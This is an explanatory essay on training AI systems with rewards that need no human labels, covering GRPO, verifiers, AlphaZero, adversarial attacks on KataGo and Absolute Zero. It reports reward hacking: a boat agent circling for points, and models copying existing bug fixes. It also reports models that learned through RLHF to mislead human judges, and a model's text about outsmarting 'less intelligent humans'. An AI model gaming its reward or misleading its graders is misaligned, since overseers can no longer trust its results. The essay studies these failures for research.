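# How to define success for an AI that learns without human examples or labels

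## What a reward signal is, and what it means to do without human references

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have applied it to board games, video games and robots, and in the last few years to the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

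The reward is a number, and for chatbots much of it comes from people, who rate answers or write correct ones in advance. A lot of recent research tries to train systems without either. Researchers have taken rewards from the rules of a game, the result of running a program, software that checks mathematical proofs, agreement among a model's own answers, a model's grading of its own work, measurements of the world, and novelty. All of these approaches share the difficulty of defining success in a form that a machine can compute, because what the machine computes may not be what anyone wanted.

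### The training loop

The learning system is the *agent*. Training changes its *policy*, which is its rule for choosing actions. The *reward function* is the rule or program that computes the reward from what happened.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the loop with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F by turning a heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, the choices that led to reward become more frequent, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The training includes no examples of correct switching and no description of what a heater does.

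Training in this loop strengthens whatever behavior the reward function scores highly, whether or not the designers wanted it. If the agent could also move the thermometer, it could set it beside the heater and earn full reward for a reading near 70 while the room stayed freezing. Training would strengthen that habit exactly as it strengthens proper heating.

For a language model, the action is a piece of text, usually a whole answer to a question, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model uses to pick each next word. The reward normally arrives once, when the answer is complete.

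### Comparing an answer with its group

A score of 1 on a question that the model always gets right provides no new information. Many current systems therefore judge each answer relative to other answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the best-known version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to one question, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average.

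If three of eight answers receive a score of 1 and the other five receive 0, the average score is 0.375. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus this average, which is 0.625 for each of the three and −0.375 for each of the five. Training raises the probability of the word choices in the three answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in the other five. The standard formula also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread. Here that is about 0.48, so the advantages become roughly +1.29 and −0.77. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that some later variants leave out this division.

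Before the division, a single success among eight answers scores 0.875 above the group average, while each of seven successes scores only 0.125 above it. Training therefore reinforces rare successes more strongly. When all eight answers receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a change to the method, therefore notes that the estimate depends on the group's size and how varied its rewards are.

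The need for an occasional success affects which tasks are suitable for training. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026. Several wanted a model to succeed on a training task at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, only about 15% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success.

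The arithmetic is the same wherever the scores come from. In the *DeepSeekMath* algorithm, a second model produces them, but a calculator, a paid expert or a coin toss could too. If one of the three answers that received 1 was wrong, it still gets the same +0.625 as the others. The program or model that decides whether an answer is correct is called the *verifier*, and Gupta and Joshi observe that the method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

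### Where the score comes from

People can supply the reward by reading two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert's book is named after it.

People can also write an answer key and have a program check the model's answers against it. One of the book's examples is to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model shows its working and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short script extracts that number and compares it with the stored answer, 77, and the model scores 1 if they match. No one reads the working, and the human contribution to the score is the answer stored beforehand.

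Sometimes there are neither ratings nor an answer key. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting for tasks that have checkable answers, and defines it as learning from substitute signals that do not rely on human effort. Some of these signals come from inside the model, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers. Others come from outside it, from sources such as a large body of existing text or problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find.

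The term "verifiable reward" can obscure whether a system relies on a *human reference*, meaning a demonstration, answer key, label or rating that a person made for the task being learned. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) follows ordinary usage in listing programs, proof checkers and reference answers together as sources of verifiable rewards. Lambert, who was on the team that coined the term, recalls that they first planned to call them "ground truth" rewards, but changed the name because a test can check a program even when many different programs would be correct. Software tests are hard to classify. Checking that a function returns 55 for the tenth Fibonacci number amounts to using a small answer key, but checking that the program finishes without crashing hardly does.

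### Why do without human references

One reason to do without human ratings is their cost. Lambert estimates that a fairly small contract for preference ratings costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks. Ratings also work best when people have rated the output of the model being trained, or of a closely related model, so a new model tends to need new ratings.

The more serious reason is that people cannot reliably grade work beyond their own ability. This problem arises well before machines become superhuman. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that non-specialists already cannot judge whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound or a piece of health advice is clinically appropriate. Experts can take over the grading for a while, but they cost more.

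Training against fallible graders also makes the grading worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, before and after the model had gone through RLHF. The training made the model better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading-comprehension test and by 18.3% on programming problems. With more time, the judges might have caught some of these mistakes. The researchers could count the mistakes only because the correct answers were already known. On tasks where nobody knows the answers, ratings would rise in the same way and look like progress.

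*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends the worry to AI systems that do research for people to review. It argues that the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss, and that some arguments may be impossible for people to follow. Raters also cannot reward good ideas they fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, treat this as a limit on what an AI can learn from human judgement.

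### What people still supply

A system that learns without human references can still contain a great deal of human work. This work can enter at four places, so any claim that a machine learned "without human data" needs checking against each.

A person may choose the tasks a system trains on. For a language model, a training task is typically a written instruction and a grader. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task. Some systems now write their own tasks, though people still decide what kind of task the system may write and in what format.

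An AI can learn without human references even if people built its verifier. People also made the rules of chess, programming languages and proof checkers. Unlike a label, which covers a single item, a proof checker can check any number of proofs that its makers never saw. Its makers decide once, as a general rule, what counts as correct, so a mistake in that rule can affect many proofs.

The agent also needs a simulated world to act in. Barber and Denain describe working copies of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg terminal, where a model can click and type without consequences. They put the price of a website replica at about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as Slack. Another complained that many of the copies on offer are buggy and useless. Any bugs in a copy become part of the environment the agent learns from.

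The fourth input is the *pretrained model*, a language model that has already learned to predict human text before it receives any reward. Lambert counts this among the main differences from older reinforcement learning, in which the policy started out random, as the thermostat's did. It is probably the largest of the four inputs and the easiest to overlook. A random thermostat will hit 70°F by luck, but a random string of words will practically never be a correct proof, and the model learns nothing from a group of eight failures. Training gets started because the model has already learned from textbooks and worked solutions, all of them written by people.

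### Success and its stand-ins

Barber and Denain describe a common training task in which some of a software project's tests fail because of a bug. The designers want the model to find and fix the bug, which is the *intended result*. The reward function measures only whether the tests pass. A measurable quantity that stands in for the intended result is a *proxy*.

Designers also have to choose what counts as the intended result. Gupta and Joshi note that if designers care about valid reasoning, a correct answer that the model reached through faulty steps counts as wrong.

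A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, such as a patch that passes every test but leaves the bug in place. A *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. For example, a checker that compares answers character by character will reject "0.5" if the answer key contains "1/2". Gupta and Joshi's survey combines the rates of both errors into a factor that scales the learning signal, but the errors have different effects. False negatives withhold reward from right answers, while false positives reward wrong ones, which the group comparison then makes more likely.

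*Reward hacking* is getting a high reward without achieving the intended result. A researcher told Barber and Denain about models that look through later versions of the same software project, where a human programmer has already fixed the bug. The tests pass, and the bug may even be gone, but the model did not find or fix it itself. Sources disagree about how easily models can hack automatic checkers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes rewards from deterministic checkers, including test suites, as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the policy. But Barber and Denain's interviewees, who build and use such graders, said resistance to hacking was the most important mark of a grader's quality, and one said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. The interviewees' experience should count for more, because a deterministic checker can still test the wrong thing.

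A *grounded reward* is determined by something outside the model's own opinion, such as the final position in a game of chess. A score that a model gives its own essay is not grounded. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) calls methods like this self-referential, because the reward comes entirely from the model's own outputs. A grounded reward can still be only a proxy for the intended result. Test results are grounded, for example, but code that passes its tests may still have a bug.

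### What is true and what is worth having

Writing on this subject often confuses what makes an answer true with what makes a result worth having. Two of Lambert's examples show the difference. The question of who is president of the United States has a right answer. Lambert also asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printed both poems, and asked which was better, which no fact can settle.

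In mathematics and programming too, whether an output passes a check is a different question from how good it is. A proof checker will accept a valid proof of a theorem that no mathematician would care about. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees remarked that many programs can pass the same set of tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others, and the tests do not distinguish them.

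The word "value" adds to the confusion. Lambert points out that it means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning, but a principle about what matters in ethics. An agent can estimate future reward very accurately even if that reward is worth nothing to anybody. Lambert also cites David Hume's argument that claims about what ought to be don't follow from claims about what is. Running a program or finishing a proof establishes only what is. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) acknowledges that AI often outperforms unaided human overseers, but argues that judging whether a system's behaviour fits human intentions requires grounding in people, especially in unfamiliar situations.

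The experiments mostly test whether answers are correct. He et al. restrict their study to tasks with checkable answers and exclude general self-grading. Gupta and Joshi found 46 studies that trained a model, and most of the tasks in them were mathematical problems, for which someone had already decided that correct answers were worth having.

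## AlphaZero, where the rules of a game define success

The rules of chess determine who has won, and winning is the players' goal, so nobody has to design a reward. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) describes how AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) using only the results of its games as a reward. AlphaZero began by moving at random and trained without human games. It learned through *self-play*, a form of training in which a system provides its own opponents or tasks.

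### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The search uses these outputs to look ahead. In each simulation, it follows a line of play from the current board until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, then runs the network on that position. It favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far, or have been tried only a few times. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports that AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training.

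The search then turns its visit counts into new move probabilities. If 480 of the 800 simulations began with the same knight move, that move gets a probability of 0.6, even if the network gave it only 0.3. AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides this way until the game ends. It then applies the rules and records +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

Every position from the game becomes a training example. The network has to predict the search's probabilities, π, and the final outcome, z. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce this quantity:

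l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's estimate of the outcome and p is its set of move probabilities. If the estimate was +0.2 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search, so training moves the probability of the knight move from 0.3 towards 0.6. The last term, in which c is a constant, discourages very large parameters. The updated network then guides the search in later games, so the search produces better moves for the network to learn from.

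AlphaZero's reward is grounded in the rules of the game, even though the search probabilities come from AlphaZero itself. The search applies the real rules to every move it considers, and when a line of play reaches the end of a game, the rules determine its score. The network is also trained to match its estimates to the results of finished games.

The human contribution was small. The 2017 version of Silver and colleagues' paper lists the rules, a format for the network's inputs and outputs that reflects the board and the way pieces move, and the typical number of legal moves, which the designers used to set how much randomness to add. They also cut off very long games of chess and shogi and counted them as draws. AlphaZero did not have to learn which moves were legal, because the program set the probability of illegal ones to zero. It used no pretrained model, and the rules supplied the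 task, the verifier and the simulated world.

### Training times and match results

DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. It tested the chess copy against Stockfish and the shogi copy against Elmo, which were both champion programs, and the Go copy against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier program.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games |
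| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games |

The other 839 chess games were draws. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after two, but only with a great deal of hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games, so nine hours of chess training would have taken a single chip about five years. The 2017 version of the paper reports 44 million chess training games.

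During matches, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Its network had evidently learned which few moves were worth examining.

### AlphaGo and the human games

Programmers had written good rules of thumb for judging chess positions, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that nobody managed this for Go. Go programs had to learn such knowledge from data. DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, began with human games. One of its networks learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning, while a second learned to predict the winner of a game. In March 2016, AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles.

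AlphaGo Zero used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that after 72 hours of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

That score exaggerates the effect of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. The researchers found that two changes to the network's design each added roughly 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. For a fairer comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

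This comparison still tested self-play only against imitation. AlphaGo Master combined AlphaGo Zero's algorithm with human games and some hand-made inputs, and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, beat Master 89–11. The match is good evidence that starting from human games brings no lasting advantage in Go, though it does not separate the effect of those games from that of the hand-made inputs.

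AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner openings and later tended to play variations that professionals had not known. But it was slow to learn "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, which human beginners learn early.

### Why the reward works in board games

AlphaZero was rewarded for winning, which was the intended result, so it had no proxy to exploit. Its designers could have rewarded captures instead, using the point values that chess teachers give beginners for each piece. That reward would have arrived much sooner than the result of the game, but it would also have discouraged sacrifices. AlphaZero gave up pieces for long-term advantage in several of its games against Stockfish, and it could learn to do so because its reward depended only on the result.

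The simulator is also exact, since a chess game inside a computer is a real chess game, whereas a copy of a website may differ from the original. It is fast too. AlphaZero took about 40 milliseconds per move in training, so it could play millions of games.

Self-play also keeps the opponent at the right level. A beginner moving at random would lose every game to Stockfish and learn as little as a language model does when all eight of its answers fail. When the beginner plays itself, one side wins every game that is not a draw. The opponent improves as the player does, so nobody has to arrange a series of stronger opponents.

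*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that keeps its style of search but no longer uses the rules to work out what follows each imagined move. Instead, it learns a model that converts the board into an internal state and makes predictions from there. MuZero remained superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, and outperformed earlier systems on a collection of Atari video games. The real rules still decided who had won each board game, and MuZero learned from those outcomes, so its definition of success came from outside the learned model.

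### When points stand in for winning

In a video game, the reward is usually the score. OpenAI trained an agent to maximize its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and described the result in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

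The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the course, but it still scored 20% higher than human players on average. The game counted the points correctly, but they were only a proxy for finishing the race.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a *shaping reward*, a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards help because an untrained agent may never reach the goal by chance, but they can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential is a number, Φ, attached to each situation, such as the distance a boat has covered along the course. The shaping reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount that the agent applies to later rewards.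 With no discount (γ = 1), a boat that circles back to its starting point gains and loses the same amount of shaping reward, whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave the boat more reward on every lap.

OpenAI's suggested remedies included human demonstrations and human ratings of the agent's behaviour. Either would probably have stopped the circling, but both bring back the human input that the score was supposed to replace. OpenAI also suggested inferring a sensible reward from many similar games, but warned that this could go wrong too.

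### Opponents that self-play never produced

An agent trained with a correct reward can still have large gaps in what it learns. Self-play tests a policy only against opponents like itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for different kinds of opponents for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero.

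Researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but could not see the network's internal parameters. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. A random player would almost always lose to the full program, so the researchers began training against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and later let KataGo use more search.

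The first adversary was trained using 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained with, a few stray enemy stones stopped its territory from counting. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, so even "the rules of Go" involve a choice by programmers. A hard-coded restriction on passing stopped the attack completely.

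The researchers then trained a second adversary against the restricted program. This *cyclic adversary* leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unrestricted KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. With ten million positions per move, which can take a good home computer over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

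The adversary loses to amateur Go players. Its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently stopped short of that. KataGo received the correct result for every game it played, so its failure was not reward hacking. Its training games presumably contained too few of these rings to correct its judgement of them.

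KataGo's developer then started a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary at first won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% against a KataGo version that examined 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the May 2024 version, which had trained on ring positions for longer. A new adversary that also used rings won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

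Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. They then tested the final KataGo against a new adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo. The new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder. But the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

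Some people had blamed KataGo's convolutional network, which works outward from small patches of the board. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This program still lost 78% of games to a cyclic adversary. The researchers think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with identical habits gives a player little reason to explore.

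*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports better results with a mixture of the two designs, which cut the cyclic attack's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, that figure is for a known adversary. Tseng and colleagues found known attacks easy to defend against, but their own defences failed against newly trained adversaries.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) examined self-play agents in small poker games and several other settings, using an adversary that removes some of an agent's available moves. In one family of poker games, well-chosen removals did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones in a version with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a version with 5,531. Further training did not help the agents recover. This weakness differs from KataGo's, since a Go opponent cannot delete legal moves, but it also suggests that self-play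 agents cope poorly with conditions outside their training.

### What another domain would need

In a DeepMind article, *AlphaZero* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggest that the method could master potentially any game of perfect information, where nothing is hidden from the players. Using it outside games first requires a result that a program can determine and that is also what people want. Essay writing has no such result. Medicine has outcomes that people care about, but no simulator can reproduce a patient exactly, and no hospital could run millions of trials.

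The domain also needs a supply of challenges that the learner can sometimes meet. In a two-player game the opponent provides them, but a system that works alone needs another source. Challenges that a learner generates for itself may leave out situations that matter later, as KataGo's did, so someone has to search for those separately.

Computer programming meets some of these conditions. Running a program takes little compute and gives an exact result, so systems such as Absolute Zero can use it to check tasks that a language model sets for itself.

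## Absolute Zero, where running a program decides what is correct

Running a program shows what it outputs. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to train language models without human-written questions or answers. In its system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), a single model writes short programming puzzles as the *proposer* and attempts them as the *solver*. A Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, determines the correct answers.

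### From a program to a puzzle

Each puzzle consists of a program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. The model reads a few of its earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different, then writes a new program and input. Python runs the program to get the output. For example, if the program squares a number and the input is −3, the output is 9.

The same model then has to infer whichever part AZR leaves out. In a *deduction* puzzle, it gets the program and the input and predicts the output. In an *abduction* puzzle, it gets the program and the output and infers an input that would produce that output. In the example, both 3 and −3 would count as correct, because Python runs the program on the model's answer and checks only that the result is 9.

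In an *induction* puzzle, the solver writes the program. The proposer takes a program from an earlier puzzle, then writes several new inputs and a short description. Python computes the outputs. The solver sees the description and half of the input–output pairs. Its program must also give the right outputs for the other half, so a program that merely lists the visible pairs would fail.

AZR filters the proposals before passing them to the solver. It rejects any program that crashes, returns nothing or uses certain software packages that could damage the system running it. It also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. Two matching runs don't guarantee that a third would match, but Zhao and colleagues used only two to save computing time.

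### Rewards for the solver and the proposer

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, r̄, over several attempts at the puzzle:

r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at a puzzle. If all eight fail, the puzzle may be impossible, and the proposer gets 0. If two succeed, the success rate is 0.25 and the proposer gets 0.75. If all eight succeed, the puzzle is too easy to teach the solver anything, and the proposer gets 0. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, but the formula gives its highest reward, 0.875, to a puzzle the solver gets right only once.

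During training, AZR also gives a wrong answer in the correct format −0.5 instead of 0, and a badly formatted answer −1. It then compares each score with one of six averages, one for each combination of role and puzzle type. GRPO instead compares scores only among answers to the same question.

The solver's reward is grounded because Python, not the model, determines the correct output. Running a program establishes what it returns as firmly as the rules of chess establish who has won. But the researchers wanted a model that reasons better in general, and success at these puzzles is only a proxy for general reasoning ability.

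### Gains in programming and mathematics

Zhao and colleagues therefore tested their models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems that AZR had not used in training. Most of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had extra training on code ("Coder"). For comparison, they also trained a Llama model from Meta. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved before and after AZR training. The overall gain weights programming and mathematics equally.

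| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | +13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | +3.2 |

The Qwen models improved most in mathematics, although every puzzle was about code. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model gained 15.2 points with AZR, and the general version gained 10.9. Other models that had trained on human-selected programming problems gained only 0.65 points on average. Some of the mathematics tests are small, however. The 2024 AIME, an American school competition, has 30 problems, so the Coder model's gain of 13.3 points on it amounts to four more correct answers.

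The 7-billion-parameter Coder model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best rival of its size, which had trained on 57,000 selected mathematics examples. But that rival started from the general Qwen2.5 model, and when AZR started from the same model, it scored 46.8, below the rival's 48.6. Training on human-selected problems also gave better results in mathematics alone, where the best rival scored 45.8 and AZR scored 39.1. The results are good evidence that a model can learn useful skills from its own puzzles, but weaker evidence that these puzzles are better than human ones.

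The Llama model sometimes produced disturbing text while working on a puzzle, once writing that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight. AZR's reward covers only the format and the final answer, so nothing in training discouraged such passages. A few strange sentences are poor evidence that the model was pursuing the aim they describe, but they show that training can reliably check a model's answers without checking its reasoning.

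### What people still supplied

People wrote none of AZR's training puzzles, apart from one example program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say even that was optional. But people chose the three types of puzzle, wrote the instructions for each role, set the penalties and decided what the filter should reject. Python, also created by people, serves as both the verifier and the environment the model acts in.

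Their largest contribution was again the pretrained model, which could write working programs from the start because it had learned from code that people wrote. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the training after pretraining.

The results also depend heavily on the starting model. The 3-billion-parameter model stopped improving on puzzle-like tests after about 200 training steps, while the larger models kept improving. At 7 billion parameters, the Coder model began 3.6 points behind the general model in mathematics but finished 0.7 points ahead.

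Some of the gain in mathematics may come from abilities the models already had. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a relative of AZR's models, improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points. Models from other families improved little with random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a higher score for a Qwen model does not by itself prove that the model learned anything from the reward.

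### Training with and without the filter

AZR uses Python both to choose puzzles and to mark answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much each job matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, to predict the outputs of Python programs it had proposed. In some runs, a filter admitted a puzzle to the training pool only if its program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. In others, any proposal in a readable format entered the pool.

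The researchers also varied the rewards. They rewarded the solver either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other answers, which is similar to majority voting. Under the agreement reward, an answer that appeared in 12 of 16 attempts would earn 0.75. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed. This formula leaves out AZR's exception for puzzles the solver never gets right, so an impossible puzzle earns the proposer the full reward of 1.

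The researchers ran seven combinations, first in Python and then in a much simpler test language. The table gives the share of correct answers after training.

| Filter | Proposer's success measured against | Solver's reward for | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | execution | matching execution | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | execution | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | its own claim | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
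| Off | execution | matching execution | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | its own claim | matching execution | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | execution | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | its own claim | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

In Python, accuracy rose from 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71 in every run with the filter and fell below 0.01 in every run without it, even when execution checked both rewards. The models trained without the filter also became worse at finding inputs and writing programs, two tasks they had not practised.

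When the solver is rewarded for agreement, the easiest way to increase the reward is to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Once all 16 answers match, they all receive a reward of 1, every advantage is zero, and the reward no longer changes the model. In this failure, called *collapse*, the reward stays high or rises while real performance falls far below its earlier level. In the two unfiltered agreement runs, the gap between reward and accuracy grew to about 1.0, its maximum, within roughly 200 steps. With the filter on and both roles relying on the model's own answers, the gap stayed near zero.

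The run whose proposer had access to Python's outputs collapsed faster than the other. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that a proposer with reliable feedback writes cleaner puzzles, on which the solver's answers converge sooner. That is plausible, but the comparison rests on two runs that both ended near zero.

Matching execution fails for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer began to write programs with no stable output. For example, Python can print an unordered collection of words in a different order each time it runs. The recorded output is then one of several possibilities, and a solver that understands the program perfectly may still give a different one. Pu and colleagues report that such programs filled the pool until the reward no longer carried useful information. This explains why the model stopped learning, but it is a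 weaker explanation for why accuracy fell so far below 0.14.

The simple language removes this problem. It has 15 operations, such as addition and taking the larger of two numbers, and every valid expression produces exactly one whole number. Without the filter, runs with an execution reward stayed near their starting accuracy of 0.53, while runs with an agreement reward still got worse. The execution reward therefore failed in Python because of ambiguous programs, but the agreement reward's failure did not depend on Python. The improvements with the filter are less certain in this language. Each score comes from 150 test items, so typical sampling error is about 4 percentage points.

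Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep training stable, whichever reward the solver receives. Their evidence comes from one small model and runs of at most 700 steps. The filter is itself a grounded check, so even the successful runs that rewarded agreement relied on Python to screen the training puzzles.

### Letting some failed puzzles through

The researchers then let a fixed share of failed puzzles, those that crashed or gave inconsistent outputs, pass the filter. In these runs, both roles relied on the model's own answers. When 5% of failed puzzles passed, accuracy on new Python puzzles fell only slightly, from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between reward and accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new puzzles was still 0.651 when 20% passed, but fell to 0.004 when 40% did.

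These percentages are shares of the failed puzzles, so the faulty share of the pool can be much larger. If 900 of 1,000 proposed puzzles fail and 5% of those still get in, 45 faulty puzzles join the 100 good ones and make up almost a third of the new puzzles.

The collapse at 40% did not show in the average score on a broader test. The model could no longer do the task it was training on, but its average over a mixture of tasks was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. Without a leak, the same average reached 0.619, so an engineer who looked only at this average would think the run was disappointing and miss that it had failed.

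In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. This is hard to reconcile with the run where a 5% leak from the start did almost no harm, and one run is not enough to tell whether the timing matters.

Filters can also help where no program can compute the answer. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, trained a model to write and answer questions that require a web search. The proposer could have earned a high reward by asking questions with no correct answer. To prevent this, they admitted a question only if the solver could answer it from the documents the proposer had found while writing it. The method depends on people more than AZR does, since it begins with a supplied set of answers.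 It also relies on a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

### When the proposer stops producing useful puzzles

A strict filter does not ensure a steady supply of new puzzles. In the run where execution checked both rewards, Pu and colleagues saw the model learn quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 as it reused old puzzles, and then hardly at all. With a strict filter, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool late in training. They attribute this to a shortage of new puzzles at the right difficulty, and loosening the filter did not help.

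A proposer can also keep writing valid questions that are too similar. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) studied a mathematics system in which no program checks the answers. Most of the loss of variety in its questions happened between the first and second rounds of training, and measures of repeated wording did not detect it.

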